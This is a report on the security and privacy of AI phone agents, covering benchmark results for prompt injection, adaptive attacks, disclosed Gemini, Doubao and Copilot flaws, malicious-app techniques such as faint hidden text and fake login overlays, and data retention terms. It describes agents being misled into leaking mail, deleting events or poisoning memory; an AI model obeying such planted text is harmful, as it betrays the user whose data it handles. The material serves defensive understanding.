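The 82.2% here is not directly comparable with the 66.9% for Gemini 3 Pro in *MobileWorldSafety*. Chen and colleagues count partial attacks and exclude failed runs, while Deivasigamani and colleagues count only completed attacks and include every trial. The attackers' goals also differ, and a model that readily looks up a build number might refuse to forward a contract.

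Neither study shows how a commercial assistant would perform. Google and Anthropic have released newer models than Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents also ran without the filters and confirmations that companies add to their products. Chen and colleagues say that agents that must ask before consequential actions may behave differently.

### When the attacker adapts

Both of those tests used attacks that researchers had written in advance, but a determined attacker can watch an attack fail and rewrite it. In *Mobile Probe*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the difference this makes in November, using software that revised each attack based on the agent's response.

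The test had 83 attacks in 12 apps on simulated phones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, ready-made attacks from earlier tests succeeded 6.8% of the time and adaptive ones 85.1%. Nearly half of the 83 relied on fake dialog boxes inside a modified app. Among those that relied only on text in places such as emails, messages and posts, ready-made attacks succeeded 10.6% of the time and adaptive ones 81.8%.

A developer who ran only the ready-made attacks could have concluded that Gemini 3.1 Pro was fairly safe. But the comparison isn't quite even, because the adaptive software had up to 15 attempts at each task and needed about eight on average. Without revisions, the software succeeded 28.5% of the time. An older automated method with the same 15 attempts reached 56.6%, so repeated attempts account for a good part of the gap.

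Jin and colleagues also measured how often agents missed the planted text. When a security expert chose one fixed place for each attack, Gemini 3.1 Pro missed the text in 13.3% of tasks, and GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, a small model that could run on the phone, missed it in 22.9%. Placing attacks along each agent's usual route cut these shares to 4.8% and 6.0%. Jin and colleagues, unlike Chen and colleagues, kept missed attacks in the total, so the remaining misses still count as safe results.

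Many of the successful attacks would have been hard to notice. Gemini 3.1 Pro still finished the user's task in 68.1% of them, counting only tasks it could normally complete and excluding attacks meant to sabotage the task. The user would have found the meeting moved or the order placed as requested, with no obvious sign that the agent had also done something else. Attacks that added an action to the task succeeded more often than attacks that worked against it. Those meant to leak data succeeded 88.9% of the time, compared with 75.0% for those meant to sabotage the task.

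Unlike a real attacker, the researchers knew the exact task, could watch the agent perform it beforehand, and controlled the simulated phone. An attacker would have to guess what the user will ask, but some requests are easy to guess. Many people ask an assistant about today's calendar or their new messages, and an attacker could rehearse those requests on their own phone with the same product.

### What is known about newer models

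Developers report far lower attack success rates for models released since the summer of 2026, but they did not run their tests on phones. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 with its *System Card* (2026) on 24 July. According to The Decoder, the card reports that no attack succeeded against the model as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. In a wider test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8.

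OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol withstood 97.13% of indirect injections, which means about one attack in 35 succeeded (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The model resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override its instructions, so attacks hidden in outside content are evidently still harder to stop.

A low success rate is less reassuring for attacks than for accidental errors, because attackers can keep trying. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, at least one of *k* attempts would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. In Gray Swan's test in late 2025, a single strong attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases. The formula then predicts a success rate of 38% after ten attempts and over 99% after 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections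 better than rivals*. Repetition helped the attacker greatly, but less than the formula predicts, probably because an attack succeeds within a few attempts in some situations, while no version of it works in others.

An attacker can also spread the attempts over many people. If one message went to each of 10,000 phones, about 290 attacks would succeed at GPT-6 Sol's failure rate. This assumes that every phone's agent uses that model and reads the message, and that the attack is as effective as those in OpenAI's test. Most mass-produced attacks would probably be less effective.

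Results from one kind of work also don't carry over to another. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, VentureBeat reported. After 200 attempts, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Screen automation on a phone is much closer to operating a computer this way than to coding. Opus 5 may well have improved there too, but its browser result doesn't show how it would handle a phone's apps and notifications.

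The companies' figures are also hard to compare. VentureBeat's June 2026 comparison lists Gray Swan's test and an internal browser test for Anthropic, and an internal test of connected services for OpenAI. Meta published no such document for its closed models.

Some of the tests have also become too easy to measure progress. OpenAI wrote in *GPT-Red* (2026) that its latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so it trained a model to invent new attacks. Harder tests still reveal weaknesses. The security company PromptArmor says in *FrontierBreach*, its test of workplace tasks, that it successfully attacked Google's recent Gemini 4 Carbon. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

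The most recent phone result here is for Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the three phone studies tested Gemini 4, GPT-6 or Claude Opus 5, or any product with its full set of safeguards. The newer models probably resist attacks better than the ones in those studies, but nobody has yet measured how much better on a phone and against an attacker who adapts.

### Flaws in Gemini that researchers reported

Evidence about a product with its safeguards in place comes mainly from security researchers who attack it and publish their findings, usually after the company has fixed the flaw. These reports show that an attack was possible, but they do not provide a success rate that can be compared with the tests above.

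Nassi and colleagues carried out the best-known study in early 2025 and published it that August. They attacked Gemini on the web, in its mobile app and in Google Assistant, all on their own accounts. Instructions in an invitation, email or shared document took effect when the user asked an everyday question about their mail or meetings. The 14 demonstrations included making Gemini delete calendar events, pass on email contents, reveal the user's rough location, start a Zoom video stream and open the windows of a connected home.

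The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical risk. They scored each threat for the harm it could do and how practical it was, so the figure is not a success rate. They reported the flaws to Google on 22 February 2025. In a statement that June, Google said it had added more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links, and programs (classifiers) that try to detect planted instructions. The researchers estimated that, with defences in place, the risk would fall to between very low and medium. The attacks used models from the Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 generations, so the results are weak evidence of how current models would respond.

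SafeBreach found a way around Google's new defences. On 17 August 2025, about seven weeks after Google's statement, it reported that notifications from WhatsApp, Slack, text messages or any other app could misdirect Gemini's voice assistant on Android. Yair's older technique for triggering actions now failed every time, but he found another that achieved most of the same results, including control of home appliances and a Zoom video stream.

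He also achieved two things that the earlier study had not. He got Gemini to read out a false message and attribute it to one of the user's real contacts, which worked even if the attacker didn't know the contact's name. He also made the attack outlast the conversation, by saving false information in Gemini's long-term memory or setting up an action that repeated every day. Because that memory belongs to the user's Google account, a notification on the phone could affect Gemini on the user's other devices.

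A confirmation protects users only if they know what they are approving. In Yair's demonstrations, the user said yes to what sounded like a harmless question, and Gemini treated the answer as approval for something else.

Google confirmed on 14 November 2025 that improvements to its classifier had stopped the attacks, and SafeBreach published its report on 3 June 2026. According to TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users*, the changes were on Google's servers, so phone owners had nothing to install. The Hacker News (2026) found no evidence that anyone had used the technique in a real attack. However, the fix relies on recognising planted text. Chen and colleagues' scanner often missed such text when it blended in with the task. Google's classifier may be far better than theirs, but there is no published figure to judge it by.

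To exploit a third flaw, which the security company Miggo made public in January 2026, an attacker only had to send an invitation and wait for the user to ask Gemini about their schedule. Gemini gave a normal-looking answer but also created a new calendar event, with a summary of the user's private meetings in the description. In many workplace calendars, the attacker could then read that event, according to Miggo's account in Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026). Google confirmed the flaw and fixed it.

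SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* reports that Miggo concluded that defences based on spotting suspicious patterns are inadequate, because the planted text was "plausible as a user request". Creating a calendar event is also routine for an assistant and easy to undo, so a safeguard that asks for confirmation only before payments and outgoing messages would have allowed it.

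## Can another app, or a person holding the phone, misuse the agent?

Both can. A malicious app can deceive an agent or intercept what it types, and someone who picks up the phone may be able to give the agent orders. Neither has to send the user anything, so a filter for incoming messages and invitations would not stop them. The most detailed evidence on malicious apps comes from open-source agents that run on a computer, and the best-documented misuse by someone holding the phone involved Gemini on locked phones.

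### What a malicious app can do

Android isolates apps from one another, but they all share one screen, some storage and some system services. In a July 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues wrote a test app that used these shared parts to attack five open-source agent frameworks: AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM and MobA. They ran each attack 20 times per framework, on a Pixel 4 with Android 14 and a Motorola Moto G100 with Android 15. Every framework was vulnerable to at least six of the seven attacks.

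The attacks rely on two weaknesses. The first is that software can read things on a screen that people can't see. A model processes a screenshot as a grid of colour values, so it can make out text that differs too little from its background for the human eye. The screenshot also includes areas that the phone's casing or camera covers. A malicious app can hide text in either way, and a user watching the agent work wouldn't notice.

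The other weakness is that these agents send data through channels that were not designed for them. Besides the debugging link and shared storage, some agents use system broadcasts that any app can receive. These channels were adequate for testing software, but agents now use them to send names, account numbers and passwords, which another app may be able to read or alter.

| What the test app did | What counted as success | Frameworks affected |
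|---|---|---|
| Displayed text too faint for people to notice | The model read the text | 5 of 5 |
| Placed text where the display physically hides it | The model read the text | 5 of 5 |
| Covered a real app with a fake login screen | The agent tried to enter the login details | 5 of 5 |
| Altered screenshots on their way to the agent | The model read or recognised what the app had added | 4 of 5 |
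| Intercepted text that the agent sent to the phone | The app captured the sensitive details | 3 of 5 |
| Read what the agent typed, through an accessibility service | The app captured the sensitive details | 5 of 5 |
| Used the agent to pass a command to the computer | A program opened on the computer | 4 of 5 |

Attacks nearly always worked on the frameworks they applied to. For example, all five agents tried to enter login details into the fake screen in all 20 trials. A person might wonder why an app they use every day was suddenly asking for a password. This attack works only if the user has given the agent the password, which is a good reason never to include one in a request.

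In three of the seven attacks, however, success meant only that the model had read the hidden text. An agent that reads an instruction doesn't always follow it, so those results are weaker than they look. Zhang and colleagues also combined three of the attacks in one complete demonstration. The user asked AppAgent to send a WeChat message, and the test app got the agent to run a harmless command on the laptop controlling the phone. A real attacker could have used the same weakness to take over the laptop, which might hold far more than the phone.

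### Would a better model help?

A newer model would probably not help much against hidden text. The frameworks ran on GPT-4o, Qwen3-VL and AutoGLM-9B, all of which are now well behind the best models. In a separate test of faint text, Zhang and colleagues added Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GLM-4V. All six models read the text in at least 18 of 20 trials, and the small AutoGLM model missed it most often. They did not test anything newer, but a model with sharper vision would presumably read hidden text at least as well, so it would have to learn to distrust that text.

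The two interception attacks have to be fixed in the software around the model, because the test app listened while the agent typed and the model's judgement played no part. Some frameworks already had partial protection. MobA escaped the screenshot attack because it sends images straight to the computer without saving them on the phone, and Open-AutoGLM escaped the command attack because it encodes text before sending it. Other developers could copy both choices with fairly little effort. Zhang and colleagues reported the flaws to the projects through public contacts, since none of the code repositories had a dedicated channel for security reports. They had no fixes to report when they published.

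Confirmation prompts protect users less than they seem to, because an agent typically asks for approval when its model classifies a step as sensitive, and the model bases that classification on the same screen the malicious app has altered. Zhang and colleagues recommend tying confirmation to the action, so that sending a payment would always trigger a prompt, whatever the screen shows.

### How realistic the conditions are

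The attacks require a malicious app on the phone and, in these frameworks, a computer that controls the phone over the debugging link. Malicious apps do reach real phones. *Suspected Chinese-speaking hackers spy on Android phones in Romania, UAE* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes TZRat, malware that the security company ESET discovered in late September. It poses as Google's Chrome browser, asks for accessibility access and uses legitimate debugging tools to let its operators watch the screen. ESET said the app had never been on the Google Play store, and did not say how many phones it had infected. The operators were after passwords and financial information, and the attack Antoniuk describes did not involve an AI agent.

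Malware as powerful as TZRat gains little from an agent, because it can already watch the screen and collect passwords, but a weaker app gains more. One of the interception attacks needed no Android permission, and the first two attacks in the table needed only permission to display things over other apps. An app with so little access can't send a WeChat message itself, but it may be able to get the agent to send one. This is the confused deputy problem again, with the malicious app in place of the stranger who sends an invitation.

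The debugging link is a much rarer condition, because it is off by default and most phone owners have no reason to switch it on. Zhang and colleagues say that agents built into phones need separate analysis because they have different privileges and may have undisclosed defences.

Some of the results would not apply to a system-level agent. Gemini needs no computer or debugging link to operate apps, so the command attack has no direct equivalent there. It also uses a separate virtual display, where anything a malicious app draws over the user's real screen may not appear. On iPhones, ordinary apps can't draw over one another.

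Hidden text is the attack most likely to work on other agents, since any agent that works from screenshots could read it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could hide instructions in a picture and send it through a chat app, without needing a malicious app. Their seven attacks did not include this, but such a picture could appear on Gemini's virtual display if Gemini was operating the chat app.

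### DARKNAVY's work on the Doubao phone

The security research team DARKNAVY studied the agent built into one of the first phones to come with ByteDance's Doubao, and Positive Technologies' *AI‑powered smartphone* (2026) summarises the findings. The agent runs with elevated system privileges so that it can tap, read the screen and install apps, and weak authentication could let an attacker use those privileges. In some situations, the agent also uploads a compressed screenshot to a cloud server for analysis. Android lets apps block screenshots of sensitive screens, but not every developer uses this feature, so the uploaded images may contain private details.

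DARKNAVY also pointed to the short delay between the agent's decision and its tap. If the screen changes in between, the agent may press a different button from the one it chose. A malicious app could deliberately change the screen during that delay, and an ordinary pop-up could presumably cause the same error.

Li Shi, a DARKNAVY researcher, described attacks on a phone's agent in *When AI starts to take actions*, a talk for the CanSecWest 2026 security conference. Shi said the team could make the agent take actions that an attacker had chosen, despite safeguards around sensitive operations and personal data. The attacks reached private messages, media and the agent's memory. The developer kept changing the defences on its servers, but one technique still worked in February 2026. Shi also saw a clear trade-off between security and usability in those defences. The talk's abstract doesn't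 name the phone, but its description fits the Doubao phone that DARKNAVY had analysed.

This is good evidence that building an agent into the operating system doesn't by itself protect it. It is weaker evidence about malicious apps, because the technique worked through text given to the model, and the abstract doesn't explain how an attacker would get that text to the agent on someone else's phone. Neither Shi nor Positive Technologies gives a success rate.

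ByteDance does not appear to have answered DARKNAVY directly, but the Doubao team had responded to earlier criticism in December 2025. According to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent*, the team confirmed that the agent holds a system-level permission, but said the agent uses it only with the user's explicit consent and never for payments or identity checks. The team also denied that the agent could capture protected screens, such as a bank's secure keyboard. It said the agent takes screenshots only when the user instructs it, and that the cloud service doesn't store the uploaded images, GMT8 Press reported.

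Most of this is compatible with DARKNAVY's findings. Both sides agree that screenshots go to the cloud, and DARKNAVY's concern was about apps that never mark their screens as protected. The point about consent is less convincing, because an attacker who misdirects the agent while it is summarising a chat relies on the consent the user gave for that task. A firm refusal to make payments would limit the damage if the refusal holds up under attack.

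DARKNAVY's published work also predates the current product. ByteDance launched a consumer version in September 2026, first on the nubia NaviX Ultra, with phone control still in beta and an option for apps to refuse automation, according to TechNode's *Doubao Phone Assistant launches consumer version with beta phone controls* (2026).

### Messages from a locked phone

In 2026, a flaw in Gemini let a person holding someone else's Android phone get around the lock screen. The technology news site The Register had been receiving reports since May that anyone holding a locked Android 16 phone could have Gemini send texts and WhatsApp messages without entering the PIN. *Google's Gemini lets strangers send messages from your locked Android phone* (Cluley, 2026) described the flaw on 17 July. It affected phones whose owners had allowed Gemini on the lock screen, and exploiting it required physical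 access to the phone.

The flaw also worked if the owner had withdrawn Gemini's access to messaging apps such as WhatsApp, and it let the person holding the phone reconnect them. The apps stayed connected after the owner recovered and unlocked the phone, so the owner could find Gemini connected to WhatsApp again with no obvious sign of who had done it.

This worked with an ordinary request because the software failed to require a PIN. Nobody had to deceive Gemini's model, so newer models' better resistance to planted text doesn't help against this kind of flaw. But programmers can fix a faulty PIN check completely, which they can't yet do for a model's tendency to follow a stranger's instructions.

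Google told The Register that it knew about the bug and would release a fix that week. Privacy Guides' *Gemini is Allowing Attackers to Bypass the Android Lock Screen* (2026) reports that Google also said the problem was not specific to its Pixel phones. PhoneArena reported that Google didn't name the affected models or versions. It is unclear whether the fix has reached every phone.

There may be a more serious flaw of the same kind. In May 2026, a security researcher described bypassing the lock screen of a fully updated Pixel 6a through a different Gemini feature. The researcher said that someone with brief access to a locked phone could switch Google accounts, change security settings, copy the owner's Gemini conversations, and set up calls and messages from the lock screen for later use. Those conversations may include details from the owner's mail and calendar. Google said it patched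 this problem in 2024, but according to Privacy Guides, the researcher says the patch covered only part of it and the flaw was still open in 2026. That claim rests mainly on one person's account.

Cluley advises owners to stop Gemini from working on a locked phone or, failing that, to turn off its calls and messages while the phone is locked. Owners would lose some hands-free convenience, such as replying to a text while driving.

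These settings don't protect a phone that is already unlocked. A colleague who borrows one to make a call could ask the agent to find and forward an email, which is quicker than searching the mailbox by hand. A confirmation prompt wouldn't prevent this, because whoever is holding the phone can approve it. Requiring a fingerprint or PIN before the agent sends the email would at least check that the owner is approving it.

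## What personal data leaves the phone, and who can see it?

Even without a malfunction or an attack, a phone agent sends a good deal of personal data to the company that runs it. The best models are too large to run on a phone, so the agent uploads screenshots or text from connected apps to the company's servers, where a model processes them. Depending on the product and the user's settings, the company may keep some of this data, train later models on it and let staff or contractors look at it.

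### The path of one screenshot

Suppose Gemini is rebooking Wednesday's taxi through screen automation. Before anything leaves the phone, the user's only choice is whether to set screen automation to "always allow", "ask every time" or "do not allow". Once the task starts, Gemini repeatedly captures the taxi app's window. An agent that takes a screenshot at every step would take about 27 in a task as long as Alibaba's café search. The user can watch, stop the task or take over, but doesn't approve the images one by one.

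The images then go to Google's cloud. Encryption in transit prevents eavesdroppers on the Wi-Fi network from seeing them, but the server has to decrypt them because the model needs readable images.

How Google handles data from Gemini depends mainly on a setting called Keep activity. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on 26 October, warns that screenshots taken during automation can include "any info visible in the app". If Keep activity is on, trained reviewers look at screenshots and Google uses them to improve its services. Google also saves the user's Gemini activity for 18 months by default, which the user can change to 3 months, 36 months or no limit.

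If Keep activity is off, Google keeps new chats for 72 hours and doesn't train its models on them. Human reviewers may still see the chats for safety reasons. Users could easily miss the exception for feedback. If they send any, Google collects up to 24 hours of their chats, including files and data from connected apps, and may keep what it reviews for up to three years.

Deleting a chat doesn't remove everything. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals. It disconnects them from the user's account before passing them to outside contractors, but that alone wouldn't remove a name or address visible in a picture. The taxi company also keeps a record of the booking under its own policy.

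Turning Keep activity off disconnects Gemini from Google Workspace, including Gmail and Google Calendar, although Gemini can still use the phone's calling and messaging apps. Gemini also can't use its remote browser, which runs on Google's computers. In the client-meeting example, Gemini might still rebook the taxi but would lose its direct connection for moving the meeting. Turning the setting back on restores access to every app that was connected before.

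Users can also expose the record themselves by sharing a chat in which Gemini operated apps. Sharing creates a public link that anyone who has it can open, so Google advises users to check the chat for private details first.

### Other people on the screen

A screenshot captures everything the app shows on that page, including data the task doesn't need. A banking app often displays the balance before the user has chosen anything, and an inbox shows the senders and opening words of a dozen unrelated emails. A calendar's programming interface, by contrast, can return a single event. A screenshot of the phone's real screen also captures any notification that arrives, a problem Gemini's virtual display should mostly avoid.

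Screenshots can also undercut other privacy measures. Google stores a user's location with their Gemini activity only as a general area, larger than three square kilometres and with at least 1,000 users, but a screenshot of a taxi app may show the exact pickup address. WhatsApp's end-to-end encryption stops anyone between two phones from reading a message, but the message is readable on the screen, and an agent can copy it from there to a server.

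*China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) describes a study in which the Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute examined six smartphones with AI agents. The agents could use accessibility permissions to read everything on the screen, including bank card passwords and chat logs, without notifying the user. Some phones switched the permission off after a task, but others left it on after the agent had hailed a ride.

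Much of the data an agent captures belongs to people who never agreed to its collection. A client who emails the user about Thursday's meeting hasn't accepted Google's or ByteDance's terms and has no setting for opting out. The user can't consent on the client's behalf.

Google says in the part of its notice on European and British law that it processes other people's personal data when Gemini summarises an email from a named contact. It relies on "legitimate interests" rather than asking for their consent. This legal basis lets a company process data without consent when its reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned. Asking everyone in an inbox would be impractical, but because Google doesn't ask, the sender of an email is unlikely to know that an agent has read it.

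Combining data from many apps creates another risk. Chen Tianhao, a Tsinghua University professor quoted by Sacks, argues that people seeking convenience unknowingly bring scattered information together in "a single system-level intelligent agent". Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* raises the related concern that agents will generate new datasets about people and store them where those people can't reach them. A taxi company has a record of a trip and a mail provider has a record of a meeting, but an agent's history may show who the user met, where and why.

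### Bank balances on the Doubao phone

After ByteDance's Doubao phone went on sale in China in December 2025, one user posted a video showing that a bank balance from the phone was also visible on other devices signed in to Doubao. According to Sacks, others then tried the same thing and posted videos on the social network RedNote. They found card balances, unpaid bills, digital-currency wallets and wealth-management accounts. The original video is no longer online, but a screen recording of it is.

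The videos showed that financial details had reached other devices belonging to the same account holder. The details probably passed through ByteDance's servers, since most apps sync devices that way. Some people asked whether ByteDance was also using the data to train its models. As Sacks describes them, the videos did not show this, nor did they show a stranger or an employee looking at anyone's balance.

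One possible explanation is that Doubao was synchronising the user's conversations. If the agent reads a bank balance and mentions it in a chat, that chat may appear on every device where the user is signed in. This would be far less alarming than a leak to strangers, but somebody using the family tablet could still see the balance without entering the banking app's PIN.

In a white paper translated into English in Phala's *Doubao Phone* (2025), ByteDance says it uses original user data only to answer requests and keeps it separate from training data. It also says the phone's "global memory", a record of the user's activity, is encrypted and stays on the device where possible, and that viewing it requires the lock-screen password. An industry expert cited by Sacks says this memory is off by default and that ByteDance doesn't train its models on uploaded screen images. The Doubao team says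 it doesn't store those images.

These assurances could all be true and the balances could still have appeared, because a company can delete a picture of a bank account and keep the sentence its model wrote about it. ByteDance says it retains "necessary interaction data" and clears it when it expires, but the translated text gives no retention period. ByteDance also says in one passage that the system's design ensures sensitive data is never used for training, but in another that this is only the default. The white paper is from December 2025, before ByteDance launched the consumer version in September 2026.

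### What the companies' terms allow

OpenAI's dots don't expose the same data as an agent that operates the phone's own apps. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), each dot works on its own computer, so it doesn't capture the phone's notifications. But it can read a connected mailbox or a website where it has signed in.

Xcelcor advises users to check, before they approve a login, whether a dot's work trains OpenAI's models. As a general rule, ChatGPT learns from individual users' conversations unless they opt out, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026). OpenAI's browser for web tasks follows the same data controls, according to *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. Passwords get better protection than page contents, because the user types them into a secure form that the model can't see.

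OpenAI's *How to delete and archive chats in ChatGPT* gives a 30-day limit for removing deleted chats, with exceptions for security, legal duties and chats that OpenAI has already separated from the account. *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI's help page for an agent it has since retired, allowed 90 days for removing deleted chats and their screenshots. Those terms are the clearest guide to how OpenAI has treated an agent's screenshots, but they don't apply to dots.

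| | Gemini, Keep activity on | Gemini, Keep activity off | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long the company keeps chats | 18 months by default | 72 hours | Until the user deletes them (retired agent) |
| Training | Yes | No, unless the user sends feedback | Yes, unless the user opts out |
| Human review | Yes, including automation screenshots | For safety, or if the user sends feedback | For abuse, support and legal matters, and for training unless the user opts out (retired agent) |
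| After the user deletes a chat | Reviewed chats remain for up to three years | Reviewed feedback remains for up to three years | OpenAI removes it within 30 days, with exceptions |

The terms for work accounts can differ from those in the table. Human review also happens in practice. A Tom's Guide headline reads *OpenAI paid contractors to read ChatGPT conversations*, and Google tells Gemini users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

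Deleting chats doesn't necessarily sign an agent out of websites. When a user deletes their Gemini activity, Google keeps the remote browser's data, including its login cookies, and the user has to clear that data separately. OpenAI also has a separate control for clearing its cloud browser's cookies, which signs ChatGPT out of the sites they came from.

Meta's Muse runs in Meta's cloud on a dedicated virtual machine, a software-based computer with its own browser, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Meta says it keeps the user's conversations and the machine's data out of its advertising systems and lets users opt out of training, Gear Live (2026) reports. As with ChatGPT, users have to find the opt-out setting themselves. Google also says it doesn't currently use Gemini chats to show ads. Gear Live is wary of relying on Meta's word because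 Meta paid a $5 billion penalty to the US Federal Trade Commission in 2019 over privacy violations.

Apple has made the strictest promise about retention. When it introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle requests too demanding for the iPhone, it said its servers would use personal data only to answer the request and keep none of it afterwards. That leaves nothing for staff to review or for the user to delete. The promise covers only Apple's servers, so if Siri passes details to another developer's app, that developer's terms apply.

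### What protected processing can and can't do

Processing data on the phone is the simplest protection, because a company can't inspect or lose data it never receives. Phala's translation lists several models that run on the Doubao phone, including ones that read text in pictures, search the user's data and summarise text. But these models don't do enough planning to operate an app, so the screen images still go to the cloud. Sacks reports one proposal from China that would require phones to process particularly sensitive material, such as chat logs and photo albums, locally.

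Protected cloud processing, often called confidential computing, is for work that needs more computing power than the phone has. The server runs the model in an isolated area of memory, and the hardware stops the server's operators from reading it. The phone encrypts the request so that only software in that area can decrypt it. In the strongest designs, the phone first requires cryptographic proof of exactly which software is running there, a check called remote attestation. Without this check, users have to trust that the company set up the server as it described.

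Apple's Private Cloud Compute includes this check, and Apple publishes the server software so that outside researchers can inspect it. ByteDance runs key Doubao services in confidential containers and replaces users' account and device numbers with pseudonyms for some requests. As of its December 2025 white paper, however, ByteDance was still building remote attestation.

Google has a similar system called Private AI Compute, but it apparently doesn't cover Gemini's screen automation. Google's *Android's Agentic Future* lists it among the protections for proactive features such as Magic Cue, which offers suggestions based on what the user is doing. It says many other features rely on the infrastructure behind Google's existing products. Google's terms also allow reviewers to look at automation screenshots, which they couldn't do if the only readable copies were inside a sealed system. According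 to Gear Live, Meta has promised a later version of Muse that encrypts the whole virtual machine with a key only the user holds.

When people let an agent read their mail, confidential computing protects the data mainly from anyone who can get into the company's servers, such as a curious employee or a hacker. If the company also stores nothing, it has little to hand over when a court demands the data.

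None of this stops the agent from sending data to the wrong person. The model needs readable data to work, so it can copy an address into a message whether it runs on a phone, an ordinary server or a sealed one. Stronger encryption of Muse's machine would not have kept Matt Robb's home address from the keyboard buyer. According to Techlicious, Meta has a separate system called Sentinel that reviews every internet request Muse makes. Sentinel presumably let the address through because Robb's "always allow" permissions covered it.

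## What changes when the agent is connected to an employer's systems?

An agent connected to a work account acts with the employee's access rights, which may extend beyond the employee's own data to colleagues' files, the company directory and customer records. One misled agent can therefore leak data from across the organisation. Most of the evidence comes from flaws that researchers found in Microsoft's and Google's workplace assistants, but in April 2026 an attacker broke into a company through an AI tool that one of its employees used.

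### How the agent gets an employee's rights

Suppose the client meeting is in a work calendar. The employee connects the calendar much as they would a personal account, by approving a list of permissions on the employer's usual sign-in page. The calendar service then issues an access token to the company that runs the agent, normally through a standard called OAuth. The access token often expires within hours, but the company usually also receives a longer-lasting refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens without asking the employee again.

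The provider's servers send the token with every request, and the service checks whether the token covers that kind of request and whether the employee may open that item. A read-only token will stop the agent from rewriting a contract, but the agent can usually still read every file the employee can open, even if there are 50,000 of them.

In some workplaces, an administrator connects the agent for everyone. With Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for searching company data, an administrator chooses the data sources in advance. The assistant then has "persistent access to these data sources for all user queries", according to researchers at the security company Noma, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*. Employees may never see a list of what it can read.

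### Forgotten sharing

Most large organisations have files that too many people can open. A manager might share a folder of salary reviews with the whole company to get around a login problem, then forget about it. The folder does little harm while nobody knows where to look. But an agent that searches everything an employee can open can find it in seconds and use it to answer an innocent question about pay bands. The sharing settings allow this, so the agent isn't breaking any rule.

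Over-sharing also makes every employee a more useful target. An outsider who misleads a junior employee's agent can reach anything that employee can open, including files the employee has never heard of. The attacker needs to succeed only once. OpenAI reported a success rate of one in 35 for GPT-6 Sol, and at that rate a message sent to 100 employees would work at least once about 95% of the time if the attempts were independent. They probably wouldn't be, so the true figure could be much lower.

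Correcting old sharing settings therefore reduces the harm from any vendor's agent. But the work is slow, and an employee can approve a new connection in under a minute.

### Private data, outside text and a way out

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body of AI developers, identifies three capabilities that are much more dangerous together than apart: reading private data, taking in text that outsiders may have written, and sending information out of the organisation. Some practitioners call this combination the "lethal trifecta". An agent with all three can read a stranger's instruction, collect confidential material and send it out in a single task.

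The client-meeting request needs all three, because the agent reads a private calendar, reads the client's invitation and messages people outside the company. Removing any one of them would block this kind of leak but also stop the agent from doing the job. The Forum's less drastic suggestions include processing mail only from trusted senders, limiting which parts of the inbox the agent can reach and allowing outgoing mail only to approved recipients. For this task, the employer could let the agent write only to people already on the invitation. That would stop a stranger from receiving the leaked information, but not a client who had planted the text and was on the invitation.

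An agent can leak data even without permission to send email. It may be enough that its app loads images from the internet or that the agent can save files. Employers can easily overlook these routes. In several of the flaws below, data left through features that nobody had thought of as a means of communication.

### EchoLeak and the Gemini Enterprise flaw

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office software. Aim Labs, the research team at Aim Security, found it in January 2025. An outside attacker could email hidden instructions to an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot could retrieve that email along with internal material, follow the instructions and send confidential data to the attacker's server. Researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the victim doesn't have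 to click on anything, although the employee did have to use Copilot.

Ravia (2025) described the technique for Aim Labs in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* and named it an "LLM Scope Violation", meaning that text from outside the organisation had led the model to use data that only insiders should see. Reddy and Gujral's (2025) case study, *EchoLeak*, explains that Copilot could read whatever mail and files the employee could open. Microsoft's filter for planted instructions missed the email, which read like an ordinary business request.

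Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and the details became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft said it knew of no real attacks using the flaw. It rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The scores differ even though both records list the attack as needing no account and no action from the user, so they are only a rough guide to how serious such a flaw is.

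Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside communications away from Copilot in certain contexts. An assistant restricted in this way would be much harder for a stranger to mislead, but it would also miss a client's email asking to move a meeting.

Noma found a comparable flaw in Gemini Enterprise and named it GeminiJack. An attacker could plant instructions in content that the assistant retrieved and make it disclose company data, including emails, calendars and documents. According to SC Media, Noma reported the flaw in June 2025, worked with Google to resolve it by November, and demonstrated the attack in a video. Noma published its findings on 8 December 2025.

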